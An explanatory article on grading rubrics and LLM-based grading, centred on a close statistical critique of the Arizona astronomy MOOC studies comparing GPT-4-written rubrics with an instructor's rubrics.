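# Grading Rubrics Written by GPT-4 Compared with Instructors' Rubrics

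## What a rubric does and how a language model grades with one

A rubric is a written list of criteria, with points or levels, for grading a piece of work. A criterion is one thing the grader looks for, such as "explains how each detection method works". Teachers have usually written their own rubrics and applied them by hand. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do both. Impey, Wenger and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Automated Grading of Student Writing about Science*, reported that the model GPT-4, using rubrics it had written, gave grades close on average to an instructor's in three online astronomy courses. Whether teachers can stop writing rubrics depends on what "close" means and how much of the work the model did.

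OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and newer models have long since superseded it, but the question of how model-written rubrics compare with human-written ones applies to them too. It also comes up outside schools, because AI developers use language models to judge the output of other AI systems, often against a rubric that a person or a model has to write.

### Criteria, levels, points and weights

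According to IDEA's *Guiding Learning And Assessment Through Rubrics* (2021), a rubric typically has criteria, definitions of quality for those criteria, and a scoring system, which can use numbers or words such as "proficient". The definitions of quality distinguish a rubric from a checklist, which would list "organization" without describing what good organization looks like.

An analytic rubric scores each criterion separately and adds the points. Estonia's national essay exam for ninth-graders works this way. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) describes the exam's nine criteria, including argumentation, use of source material, vocabulary and punctuation. The grader gives 0 to 3 points for each, so a perfect essay earns 27 before any weighting.

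Weights make some criteria count for more than others. In the Estonian exam for twelfth-graders, the grader picks a level from 1 to 5 for each of four components, then multiplies the level for content by 5, for spelling and grammar by 4, for style by 2 and for structure by 1. An essay at level 4 for content, 3 for spelling and grammar, 4 for style and 5 for structure earns 20 + 12 + 8 + 5 = 45 points out of 60. If the levels for content and structure were swapped, the essay would earn 49. Two rubrics with the same criteria but different weights can therefore rank the same students differently.

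With a holistic rubric, the grader assigns one level to the whole answer. Moskal and Leydens (2000), in *Scoring Rubric Development*, give a small example for a mathematics question. Dena lists 3.41, 3.42 and so on up to 3.49 and says that these are all the numbers between 3.4 and 3.5. Nakisha says there are more. The student has to say who is right and why. An answer is "proficient" if it picks Nakisha and makes clear that there are more numbers in between. It is "partially proficient" if it picks Nakisha but treats the numbers in between as finite, and "not proficient" if it picks Dena and takes her list as complete. Even a rubric this small doesn't cover every answer. A student who picks Nakisha and gives no reason fits none of the levels, so the grader has to improvise.

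### Why teachers write them, and why it takes so long

Without set criteria, two teachers may give the same essay different grades because they value different things. One teacher may also grade inconsistently. Moskal and Leydens mention tiredness, mood, and knowing whose paper it is as possible causes. For example, a teacher may check a correct answer from a failing student more closely than the same answer from a strong one. A rubric sets the criteria in advance, and the grader can refer back to it while grading. Teachers also give students rubrics before the assignment to show them what a good answer needs, and use them afterwards to explain the grade.

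Writing a good rubric is slow because the first draft usually needs changes once it is tried on real answers. The Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2018) advises developers to study existing rubrics, write a draft, and test its validity and then its reliability, with repeated rounds of feedback from experts and from the people who will grade with it. Moskal and Leydens suggest having several teachers grade the same sample answers and then discuss their differences, which they admit can take a lot of time.

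*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric that instructors had refined over several terms for a university exam on typed computer commands. For each question, the rubric lists one or more accepted solutions, since different commands can do the same job, and common mistakes with the deduction for each.

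Language models are appealing for writing rubrics because they can draft one in a single request. However, the model has no information about which mistakes last year's students made unless someone includes it in the prompt.

### One grading call, step by step

A "call" is one request to a model, in which a program sends some text, the prompt, and gets text back. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues print the whole prompt they used for the Linux exam. It begins with an instruction to act as a rigorous and concise examiner who penalises syntax errors and omissions. It then gives the format of the reply (a grade, then a justification) and the rules for partial credit, with grades in steps of 0.05. After these instructions, the program adds the relevant course material, the question, the student's answer, the maximum grade, the rubric, and a reference answer, which is an ideal answer for comparison.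 The model returns a number and a few lines of reasons.

In *Grading Massive Open Online Courses Using Large Language Models*, Golchin, Garuda and colleagues (2024) used the same astronomy courses as Impey and colleagues. They called the model separately for each student's answer to each question, so no other student's answer could influence the grade.

The order of the grade and the reasoning in a reply matters because a language model writes from left to right, and each word depends on the words before it. Karjus and colleagues told their models to explain their reasoning before grading, so the reasoning could shape the grade. The Linux prompt and the prompt of Golchin and colleagues both put the grade first, so the reasons that follow may justify the grade well but did not produce it. Golchin and colleagues say they wanted the reasons as feedback for students, not to improve the grades.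 The order probably matters less for newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they show any reply.

Another choice is whether to send the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time. Karjus and colleagues sent each essay nine times, once per criterion, so that a judgment about spelling could not affect the judgment about argument. The ninth-grade essays alone come to about 400,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), but the nine passes with their prompts came to 9.1 million and cost around $20 with GPT-4.1. *Scoring with Rubrics*, a guide to grading medical students' notes with GPT models, recommends splitting up long rubrics because models tend to perform worse when they apply lengthy criteria all at once. Earlier models were also bad at adding up the points.

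A model can write the reference answer, write the rubric, apply the rubric, or do all three. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. In the Linux exam, instructors supplied the rubric and the accepted solutions, and the models only applied them. In the astronomy courses, GPT-4 also wrote rubrics, but it worked from the instructor's reference answers, so an expert had already decided what a correct answer was. When a teacher gives a chatbot only the question and asks for a rubric, the model has to decide that as well.

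### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether repeated grading of the same work gives the same result. Validity is whether a grade reflects the knowledge or skill the teacher wants to measure.

The simplest way to check a language model's reliability is to run the same prompt several times and count the answers that get the same grade every time. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) uses this as one of its measures. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), three runs of the same prompt on university essays mostly agreed only weakly with each other, and the models' average grades showed almost no agreement with the human ones. Researchers can remove much of the variation between runs by setting the model's "temperature", which controls randomness,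 to zero, as Golchin and colleagues did, but wrong grades then repeat too.

Human grades also vary, so a model that disagrees with one human grader is not necessarily wrong. Two experts read every Estonian twelfth-grade essay, and a third reads it if their scores differ by more than 30%. In 2024, 8.5% of the 7,672 examinees needed a third reader. Students appealed 96 grades that year, and 60% of the appeals led to a higher score.

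Validity is harder to check because re-grading doesn't reveal problems with it. Moskal and Leydens point out that criteria can be clear enough for every grader to give the same score and still measure the wrong thing. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) names two main threats to validity, and both apply to rubrics. First, a rubric may omit part of what the course taught. For the question about Dena and Nakisha, a rubric that gave full marks for the right name would miss the reasoning, which is the point of the question. Second, a rubric may reward something irrelevant, such as spelling in an answer about decimals. Moskal and Leydens suggest listing the assignment's objectives and matching them with the criteria, which requires no statistics. This shows which objectives the rubric omits and which criteria probably don't belong in it.

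Either fault can go unnoticed when the grades look sensible. For example, if the students who reason well also spell well, a rubric that rewards spelling will still rank the class in roughly the right order.

### Why equal averages do not mean agreement

Grade agreement is how closely two sets of grades match on each answer. Studies of model grading mostly report some combination of four statistics.

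- The mean difference is one grader's average grade minus the other's.
- Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how far one grader's grades rise in step with the other's.
- The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in grades comes from real differences between the answers and not from the graders; its "consistency" version ignores a constant gap between graders, and its "absolute agreement" version counts it.
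- Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the chance level.

Essay studies mostly use kappa with quadratic weights, the most common measure in the research reviewed in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025). It penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between the two grades for the same answer to the average squared gap that random pairing of the grades would give.

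Suppose an instructor gives three answers 2, 5 and 8 points out of 10, and three other graders mark the same answers.

| Grader | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Mean | Correlation with instructor | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | | |
| Reversed | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Flat | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | undefined | 0 |
| Generous | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 0.75 |

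The reversed grader matches the instructor's average exactly but gives the best answers the lowest grades and the worst answers the highest. The flat grader also matches the average, by giving every answer the same grade. The generous grader's average is the furthest from the instructor's, but it is the only useful grader of the three, because subtracting 2 points from each of its grades would reproduce the instructor's. Judged by correlation alone, it would look perfect, even though none of its grades match. Its intraclass correlation is 1 for consistency and 0.82 for absolute agreement.

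Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that kappa depends heavily on how the scores are distributed, so values from different studies can be compared only roughly. This caution applies to the results in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026). The best model tested, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a kappa of 0.60 against human scores on a set of essays with holistic grades, but only 0.41 and 0.32 on two sets with analytic grades. Models may be better at giving a single overall grade, but the three sets also differ in their writers and scoring scales, and the comparison cannot separate these causes.

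In real grades too, a model can match the human graders' average and still disagree with them on single questions. In the Linux exam, the human graders' average was 5.41 out of 10, and GPT 5.2 with the rubric averaged 5.40. On single questions, worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points, GPT 5.2 was off by 0.132 points on average, while the human graders differed from each other by 0.028. Claude Opus 4.6, with the same rubric, had an average further from the humans', at 5.05, but was slightly closer to them than GPT 5.2 on single questions, with an average error of 0.124.

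## The astronomy-course experiment and what its statistics show

The claim that GPT-4 can write a usable rubric comes from one experiment at the University of Arizona, which the same group described in two papers. One, by Golchin and colleagues, circulated in 2024 and appeared in January 2025 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Computational Linguistics. The other, by Impey and colleagues, was posted in December 2024 and accepted by the *International Journal of Artificial Intelligence in Education*. The GPT-4 grades are the same in both. The conference paper also covers an older model, GPT-3.5, and gives the errors on single answers, while the journal paper adds a significance test on all the answers together. Readers need both papers to judge the result, because the averages in the journal paper look better than the single-answer errors in the conference paper.

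### The courses, the answers and the instructor

The three courses, offered on the online course platform Coursera, cover astronomy, astrobiology (the study of possible life beyond Earth) and the history and philosophy of astronomy. Nearly 225,000 people in 190 countries have enrolled. No instructor can grade that much writing, so the students grade each other with the instructor's rubric. Each student must grade three or four classmates' assignments or lose 20% of their own grade, and the final grade is the median of the peers' grades. Impey and colleagues cite an earlier study of the astronomy course that found only a moderate correlation (0.49) between peers' and instructors' grades. They mainly wanted to know whether GPT-4 could grade better than the peers. The last of their three research questions was whether it could also write the rubric.

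The researchers used 12 questions: five from astronomy, three from astrobiology and four from history and philosophy. The astronomy questions are worth 9 points each, except the first, which is worth 6. The astrobiology questions are worth 10 and the history questions 4. For each question the researchers took ten answers, 120 in all, mostly a few hundred words long. (The papers differ on whether 120 people wrote them or ten people in each course. It matters a little, because several answers by one person carry less information than the same number by different people.)

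Most students in these courses get full marks, and the first random samples consisted almost entirely of full-mark answers. The researchers therefore picked answers whose peer grades covered the whole range, without looking at the content. This was sensible, since any generous grader will agree with the instructor on excellent answers. However, the sample has many more weak answers than a real class, so its grading errors are not those to expect in the running course. Choosing by peer grade may also have made the peers look somewhat worse, because it tends to select answers they graded unusually harshly.

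One instructor, Matthew Wenger, who co-authored both papers, graded all 120 answers without seeing the peers' grades. Both papers measure the peers and the models against his grades. For GPT-4, Golchin and colleagues used the gpt-4-0613 snapshot at temperature zero.

### What GPT-4 received

GPT-4 graded every answer three times, with three different prompts. Each prompt contained the question, the instructor's reference answer, the student's answer and an instruction to grade "step by step".

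- The answer-only prompt had no rubric. Apart from the reference answer, GPT-4 had only the maximum grade to go by.
- The instructor-rubric prompt added Wenger's rubric, the one the peers used.
- The GPT-4-rubric prompt was identical except that a rubric by GPT-4 replaced Wenger's.

For each course, the researchers sent GPT-4 a separate request with the course name, the questions, the reference answers and the number of points for each question. They asked it to write an unbiased and adaptable rubric for each question, using whole-number points. GPT-4 saw neither the instructor's rubric nor any student answers at this stage. The printed example of the request describes the astrobiology course as one for undergraduates majoring in astronomy, although the courses are for people with no background in science. How GPT-4's criteria compare with Wenger's is a separate question from what grades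 they produce. How much the reference answers contributed is also a separate question, and every prompt included them.

Both papers print GPT-4's grading of one answer to an astronomy question about telescopes. The question asks for an advantage of large telescopes, the reason for putting telescopes in space, and at least two wavelength regions beyond visible light that astronomers use. Each of the three parts is worth 3 points, and Wenger's rubric allows scores of 3, 2 or 0. Wenger gave the answer 6 out of 9. GPT-4 gave it 7 with the answer-only prompt and 6 with Wenger's rubric. Golchin and colleagues present this as an example of how a rubric helps.

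GPT-4's reasons for the 6 are wrong. It took off 2 points for a lack of specific wavelength regions, but the first sentence of the student's answer names gamma rays, X-rays, infrared and radio waves, all of which are in the reference answer. GPT-4 then gave this part 1 point, which the rubric doesn't allow. Since GPT-4 wrote the grade first, it may have fitted its reasons to the total. The error looks like a hallucination, meaning an invented fact, though Golchin and colleagues report that they saw none in the grades or feedback. This is only one answer out of 120, but because GPT-4's total matches the instructor's exactly, it would count as a perfect success in every statistic that follows.

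### Average grades and the pooled test

With either rubric, GPT-4's average grades were fairly close to the instructor's on most questions. Six of the 12 questions illustrate the range.

| Question (maximum) | Instructor | Peers | GPT-4, answer only | GPT-4, instructor rubric | GPT-4, own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy 1 (6) | 3.90 | 5.15 | 4.75 | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| Astronomy 3 (9) | 7.50 | 7.40 | 7.60 | 7.30 | 7.60 |
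| Astronomy 5 (9) | 5.50 | 7.40 | 6.20 | 5.90 | 6.35 |
| Astrobiology 3 (10) | 7.90 | 9.05 | 8.10 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| History 3 (4) | 2.70 | 3.40 | 3.65 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| History 4 (4) | 2.40 | 3.80 | 3.25 | 2.70 | 2.95 |

The instructor's average of 2.40 in the last row comes from Impey and colleagues. Golchin and colleagues print 2.20, but that can't be right given the average error of 1.40 points they report for the peers on this question. If the instructor's average were 2.20, it would differ from the peers' average by 1.60 points, and the average error can't be smaller than that difference.

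With all 12 questions put on a scale of 0 to 100, peers graded about 12 points higher than the instructor on average, and GPT-4 with the answer-only prompt graded almost 10 points higher. GPT-4's gap fell to 3.5 points with the instructor's rubric and 4.5 with its own, so either rubric removed more than half of it. This is the study's main evidence in favour of model-written rubrics.

Impey and colleagues tested these gaps with a Friedman test on the pooled grades, converted to percentages. For each answer, the test ranks the grades from the instructor, the peers and GPT-4 with each prompt, then checks whether some graders' grades rank higher than others' more often than chance would produce. They chose a rank-based test because the grades bunch near the top of the scale, which breaks the assumptions of more common tests. They then used Conover's test to compare the graders in pairs.

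The instructor's grades differed significantly from the peers' grades and from those GPT-4 gave with the answer-only prompt (p < 0.001 for both). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two graders had no tendency to differ. The test found no significant difference between the instructor's grades and GPT-4's with either rubric (p = 1.000), or between GPT-4's grades with the instructor's rubric and those with its own rubric.

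A p-value of 1.000 is partly a product of the Bonferroni correction, and it does not prove that the grades are the same. Five sets of grades make ten pairs, and each pair tested adds another chance of a false positive. To compensate, the correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons and caps the result at 1. If it covered all ten pairs, any uncorrected value of 0.1 or more would appear as 1.000.

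The test also cannot detect errors that cancel out, because it only measures whether one grader tends to grade higher or lower than another.

Impey and colleagues calculated the root mean square difference between GPT-4 and the instructor for each course. This is the square root of the average squared difference, so it gives large differences more weight than small ones.

| GPT-4's prompt | Astronomy | Astrobiology | History |
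|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Instructor rubric | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Own rubric | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

These figures are in points, and the courses have different maximums, so the two values of 0.49 in the last row are about 6% of the available points in astronomy but 12% in history. Impey and colleagues say that GPT-4 matched the instructor less well in the history course, where the questions are open-ended and an answer can be partly speculation.

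### The same rubrics with GPT-3.5

Golchin and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, grade with GPT-4's rubrics. On the third astrobiology question, which asks whether life could exist on a particular planet, GPT-3.5 gave an average score of 5.03 out of 10, and GPT-4 gave 7.50. The instructor's average was 7.90. Both models graded the same ten student answers with the same rubric and reference answer, so the difference of almost 2.5 points between them comes from the grader.

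GPT-3.5 also graded poorly with the instructor's rubrics. On the first history question, it gave all ten answers 2 points out of 4, while the instructor averaged 3.50. Over all 12 questions, its average error on single answers rose from 1.18 points without a rubric to 1.33 with the instructor's rubric and 1.37 with GPT-4's, which was slightly worse than the peers' 1.35. When GPT-4 graded, the corresponding errors were 1.01, 0.92 and 0.94.

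The experiment therefore tests a model-written rubric only in combination with a particular grader. GPT-4's rubrics could work well for GPT-4 because it interprets their vague parts as the instructor would, while a weaker model may interpret them differently. Newer models are generally better graders than GPT-3.5, but the experiment can't show how well they, or human teaching assistants, would grade with these rubrics.

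### Testing for equivalence

Impey and colleagues found no significant difference and conclude that GPT-4's rubrics are about as useful as the instructor's for this kind of grading. The data may be consistent with that conclusion, but a non-significant result doesn't establish it. Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a conventional p-value can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but cannot support it.

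The Arizona results contain an example of this problem. When Impey and colleagues repeated their test for each course separately, they found no significant differences between any of the graders, not even between the instructor and the peers. The peers' grades had not improved, but each test included fewer answers, as the researchers explain. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results* that if two non-significant results count as a successful replication, studies with small enough samples will almost always succeed.

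The mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and nearly all of them relied on a non-significant test. He recommends an equivalence test, in which researchers assume that the difference is large enough to matter and check whether the data rule this out.

This requires a margin, which is the largest difference that would still be too small to matter, preferably fixed before anyone sees the data. In an example from *Making 'null effects' informative*, patients with back pain mark their pain on a 100 mm line. They start to describe themselves as slightly better, rather than unchanged, when the mark moves by about 9 mm, so researchers can treat smaller differences between two treatments as unimportant.

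The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests. Let D be the average difference between two graders, m the margin, and SE the standard error, which for paired grades is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of answers. The two test statistics are

t₁ = (D + m) / SE and t₂ = (D − m) / SE.

A high enough t₁ rules out a difference of −m or lower, and a low enough t₂ rules out a difference of +m or higher. Both tests have to succeed. An easier way to do the same thing is to check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and +m.

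Neither Arizona paper states a margin or runs such a test. For GPT-4 with the instructor's rubric, though, Impey and colleagues report the average and spread of the differences on single answers, which is enough to try the test roughly. Suppose that differences of up to 5 points out of 100 don't matter, which is half a letter grade if each letter covers ten points. In astronomy, GPT-4's grades were 1 point higher on average, with a spread of 15 points over 50 answers. The standard error is 15/√50, or 2.1, so t₁ is 2.8 and t₂ is −1.9. Astronomy passes because t₁ is above 1.68 and t₂ is below −1.68, but the other two courses do not pass.

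| Course | Answers | GPT-4 minus instructor | Spread | 90% interval | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 50 | +1 | 15 | −2.6 to 4.6 | Yes, just |
| Astrobiology | 30 | +2 | 17 | −3.3 to 7.3 | No |
| History | 40 | +8 | 22 | 2.1 to 13.9 | No |

The intervals are approximate because the published figures are rounded and the grades are skewed, but they show a difference between two results that are both labeled "not significant". In astrobiology, the average gap is small, and more answers might have shown the grades to be equivalent. In history, the interval excludes zero and extends well past 10 points, which suggests that GPT-4 really did grade more generously than the instructor.

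The papers don't give the spread of the differences for GPT-4 with its own rubric, but its grades would not meet a margin of 5 points. The average gap over all 120 answers is 4.5 points, so the spread would have to be about 3 points for the confidence interval to end below 5, and GPT-4's typical error on a single answer was about 14. The grades would probably meet a margin of 10 points. Whether grading with GPT-4's rubric is equivalent to the instructor's grading therefore depends on whether a teacher can accept averages that may be 6 or 7 points too high.

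The same approach shows how many answers a study needs. Lakens's formula, adapted for paired grades, gives about 8.6 × (spread ÷ margin)² answers for an 80% chance of success if the true difference is zero. With a spread of 18 points, roughly what the Arizona figures imply for all the courses together, a margin of 5 points requires about 110 answers. The study had 120, enough to test the pooled average at that margin. The ten answers to a single question could only support a margin of about 17 points.

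### A test that could not fail

For single questions, both papers use a different test, which has a more basic problem. It uses bootstrap resampling, in which a program draws new samples of ten grades from the original ten, with repeats allowed, to see how much the average varies. The researchers drew 10,000 samples for each question and found no significant difference on any question, for the peers or for GPT-4.

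That includes the fourth history question, where the peers averaged 3.80 out of 4 and the instructor 2.40. Impey and colleagues report p = 0.61 for this gap. Their table gives uncertainties of 0.19 and 0.15 for the two averages, which combine to a standard error of 0.24. The gap of 1.40 is almost six times that, so an ordinary test would put p far below 0.001.

The other p-values are also odd. If two graders didn't differ, p-values would spread evenly between 0 and 1, and about half would be below 0.5. The table in Impey and colleagues has 48 p-values, and the lowest is 0.48. P tends to be close to 0.5 where the gap between the averages is large, and it is 1.00 where GPT-4's average equals the instructor's, as on the first history question with the answer-only prompt.

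One would expect this pattern if the program counted how many resampled gaps were at least as large as the observed one without first shifting the grades to make the two averages equal. Without that shift, resampled gaps cluster around the observed gap, so about half of them exceed it, whether it is a tenth of a point or three points. The papers describe the calculation only briefly, so this explanation is inferred from the numbers. If it is right, the test could not have found a difference between any two graders.

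The pooled Friedman test doesn't have this fault, so the comparison in Impey and colleagues still holds, within the limits already described. Golchin and colleagues report no pooled test, so their first finding, that the models' and the instructor's averages do not differ significantly on any question, should carry no weight. Their table of errors on individual answers is much more useful.

### Errors on single answers

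The root mean square differences are calculated from question averages, so they don't measure how far GPT-4 was off for a typical student. In astronomy, GPT-4's question averages with its own rubric differed from the instructor's by 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, −0.35 and 0.85 points. The mean of the squares of these differences is 0.239, and its square root is 0.49, which matches the published figure. The other eight values in the table follow from the question averages in the same way.

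The calculation thus uses five numbers for 50 students, and errors in opposite directions on the same question cancel before the squaring.

Golchin and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute difference between the two grades for each answer before averaging. They give the result for every question and for all 12 together. The rest of this table shows the average of their figures within each course, in points.

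| Grader | Astronomy | Astrobiology | History | All 12 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| GPT-4, answer only | 0.76 | 1.57 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4, instructor rubric | 0.86 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4, own rubric | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

Some of the rankings change considerably when errors are measured on single answers instead of averages. In astrobiology, the GPT-4 rubric had the lowest root mean square difference, 0.37, but on single answers GPT-4 with this rubric was off by 1.50 points, no better than the peers. In astronomy, the answer-only prompt had the worst averages but the smallest errors on single answers.

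The third astrobiology question accounts for much of this. Impey and colleagues describe GPT-4's agreement with the instructor there as excellent, and the averages with GPT-4's rubric, 7.50 and 7.90, are close. But GPT-4's average error was 2.00 points out of 10, larger than the peers' 1.85. The instructor's grades had a standard deviation of 2.70, and GPT-4's only 0.92. GPT-4 gave most answers grades near the middle of its range, while the instructor separated good answers from bad ones. Golchin and colleagues noticed this tendency more generally. The models rarely gave a zero where the instructor did, and were less likely to give full marks.

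The overall figures support the main claim better. GPT-4's average error was 0.94 points with its own rubric and 0.92 with the instructor's, which is the best evidence in either paper that the two rubrics work about equally well for GPT-4. Both errors are about 14% of the maximum grade, compared with 21% for the peers. However, the error with no rubric was only 1.01 points, or about 16%. Wenger's rubric, written by the person who set the standard, therefore reduced GPT-4's average error by less than a tenth of a point. Since a good rubric made so little difference, a mediocre one could easily have done about as well, and the experiment was unlikely to distinguish between them.

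Another table in Golchin and colleagues helps to judge whether these errors are large. It gives the errors after resampling, which are roughly double, at 2.01 for GPT-4 with its own rubric. Resampling shouldn't change the average error if the two grades for each answer stay together. The program appears to have resampled each grader's grades separately, and so compared the instructor's grade for one answer with GPT-4's grade for another. The table therefore can't be used to estimate GPT-4's error, but it shows how large the error would be if GPT-4's grades were assigned to answers at random.

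Against this baseline, GPT-4 with its own rubric did well in astronomy, where its error was 0.80 points, compared with 2.27 for random pairing. In astrobiology the errors were 1.50 and 3.08. In history they were 0.70 and 0.89, and on the fourth history question 0.95 and 0.99. The history errors are small mostly because the course used a 4-point scale. GPT-4 had little success in identifying which of the history answers the instructor thought better, and using the instructor's rubric didn't help, with an error of 0.80 compared with 0.89 for random pairing.

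Impey and colleagues recognize that students care more about their own grade than about the class average, but they compare grades student by student only for GPT-4 with the instructor's rubric. The spreads for GPT-4 are the 15, 17 and 22 points used in the equivalence calculation above; for the peers they were 26, 20 and 27. The worst case the paper describes is a very long, rambling astrobiology answer. The instructor saw that it was largely wrong, but the peers gave it full credit and GPT-4 also graded it much too high. The paper makes no such comparison for GPT-4's own rubric, so the error table is the only evidence about individual students under that rubric.

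The paper also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.92 and describes the reliability as excellent, but it doesn't specify which grades or which version of the statistic were used. One common version estimates the reliability of the graders' average, which is always higher than that of a single grader. If 0.92 refers to the average of all five sets of grades, the value for a single set would be about 0.70. Three of the five sets also come from the same model, so they would be expected to agree with each other.

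### One instructor as the standard

Wenger wrote the assessment material, the rubrics and the reference answers, and then gave the grades that count as correct. The rubrics, reference answers and grades therefore all reflect the same idea of a good answer, which makes the comparison clean in that respect. However, the results show only how closely other grades match one person's grading.

No second instructor graded the answers, so GPT-4's errors can't be compared with the gap between human graders, as they can for the Linux exam. GPT-4 would be as good as a colleague if two astronomers differed by 14% on answers like these, but much worse if they differed by only 5%. Instructors seem especially likely to disagree on the history questions, one of which is about what astronomy meant to nomads in 20,000 B.C.

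The design also can't show whether GPT-4's rubric was ever better than Wenger's. Golchin and colleagues say they tried model-written rubrics because a model trained on so much text might write better ones than an instructor. But if GPT-4's rubric included something that Wenger's missed, and GPT-4 graded accordingly, the study would count the resulting grade as an error. Impey and colleagues acknowledge that instructors are fallible, but treat them as perfect for the purposes of the study.

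### The case for low-stakes use

The researchers present the work as a pilot study. Impey and colleagues list the small sample and the deliberate choice of answers among its limitations. They add that the instructor, the peers and GPT-4 may have interpreted the rubrics differently. Students may also be able to fool an automated grader, a possibility the study didn't test. Golchin and colleagues warn that a model may favour certain writing styles or cultural norms because of its training data.

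The researchers argue that GPT-4 can be worth using even if it doesn't grade as well as an instructor. These courses are free and carry no credit, so a wrong grade does little harm. An instructor can't grade tens of thousands of essays, and the alternative is peer grading, which overall was further from the instructor's grades than GPT-4 was. GPT-4 also explained its deductions at length, while peers often left very short comments or none. The error figures support this argument in astronomy and history. In astrobiology they support it only when GPT-4 has the instructor's rubric, because with its own rubric it did no better than the peers.

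University courses are different because their grades count towards a degree. Impey and colleagues plan to try GPT-4-style grading next in large introductory science classes. At first, it would only provide feedback while students are still learning, and it would use the instructor's reference answer and rubric.

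## The instructor's criteria and GPT-4's criteria side by side

In the Arizona experiment, GPT-4's errors were about the same size with its own rubric as with Wenger's, but the two rubrics may still reward different things. The published rubrics allow a direct comparison for six of the 12 questions. Impey and colleagues print Wenger's rubrics for all 12 and GPT-4's for the four history and philosophy questions. Golchin and colleagues print GPT-4's rubric for the first astrobiology question. An early version of their paper, *Large Language Models As MOOCs Graders* (Golchin, Garuda and colleagues, 2024), also includes the one for the second.

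The six missing GPT-4 rubrics include all five for introductory astronomy, the course in which GPT-4's grades followed the instructor's most closely. The sixth is for the third astrobiology question, where GPT-4 gave most answers similar grades, so readers can't check whether a vague rubric contributed to this.

### The history and philosophy rubrics

Students in this course choose one of three questions for each assignment. Wenger's rubric is the same for every question and has two criteria. An answer earns 1 point if it states which question the student chose, and 0 to 3 points for the argument and its use of course material.

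| Points | Wenger's levels for the argument |
|---|---|
| 3 | Thorough and thoughtful, and refers to course material |
| 2 | Reasonable, with one fault only: either incomplete or unclear, or no reference to course material |
| 1 | A basic attempt that is confusing or incomplete and has no reference to course material |
| 0 | Doesn't address the question and uses no evidence from the course |

GPT-4's rubric has four criteria worth 1 point each:

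- understanding of the topic
- use of course topics and sources to support claims
- clarity and completeness
- originality and creativity.

GPT-4 repeated these four criteria for every question, changing only the description of the first, which just restates the question. For the question about nomads in 20,000 B.C., the student must show a clear understanding of why astronomy mattered to them, but the rubric lists no possible reasons. Wenger's rubric doesn't either, so neither helps a grader who isn't sure what a right answer looks like.

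GPT-4's first three criteria cover roughly the same ground as Wenger's 3 points for the argument. The remaining point, a quarter of the grade, is for naming the question in Wenger's rubric and for originality in GPT-4's. GPT-4 hadn't seen Wenger's criteria, so it probably had no way to know about the naming rule.

An added criterion such as originality lowers the grade of any answer that does everything the instructor wanted and nothing more. One question asks why Enlightenment philosophers might have connected liberty with science. A student who gives the standard explanation, well supported from the lectures, can get 4 out of 4 from Wenger but only 3 with GPT-4's rubric. This would also be unfair to the students in the sample, who knew Wenger's criteria because the courses publish them with each assignment, and who had not been told that originality counted.

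Graders also find originality hard to judge consistently. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three readers score 30 Korean essays on 16 criteria, and the readers agreed only weakly on the two creativity criteria. The study was small and covered a different kind of writing, but Impey and colleagues write that current models also fall short at evaluating creative assignments. GPT-4 may therefore have added the criterion it was least able to apply.

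### The astrobiology rubrics

The first astrobiology question gives students graphs of the motion and brightness of stars with planets. Students have to identify how astronomers detected the planets, explain what can be learned about them from the data, and pick the Earth-like one. Wenger's five criteria are worth 2, 4, 1, 2, and 1 points, in that order, while GPT-4's five are worth 2 points each. Impey and colleagues print the levels for Wenger's first two criteria under each other's headings, but the early version by Golchin and colleagues has them under the correct ones.

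| What earns points | Wenger | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics of the planets | 2 | 4 (2 for identifying them, 2 for explaining why the data reveal them) |
| Detection methods | 4 | 4 (2 for identifying them, 2 for explaining them) |
| Picking the Earth-like planet | 1 | 2 |
| Clear, detailed writing | 2 | none |
| Use of data from the graphs | 1 | none |

GPT-4 dropped the separate criteria for clarity and data, although the word "clear" still appears in its two criteria for explanations. It moved their 3 points to the criteria for the physical characteristics and the Earth-like planet. A student who guesses between the two planets now has an even chance of earning 2 points out of 10, compared with only 1 point in Wenger's rubric.

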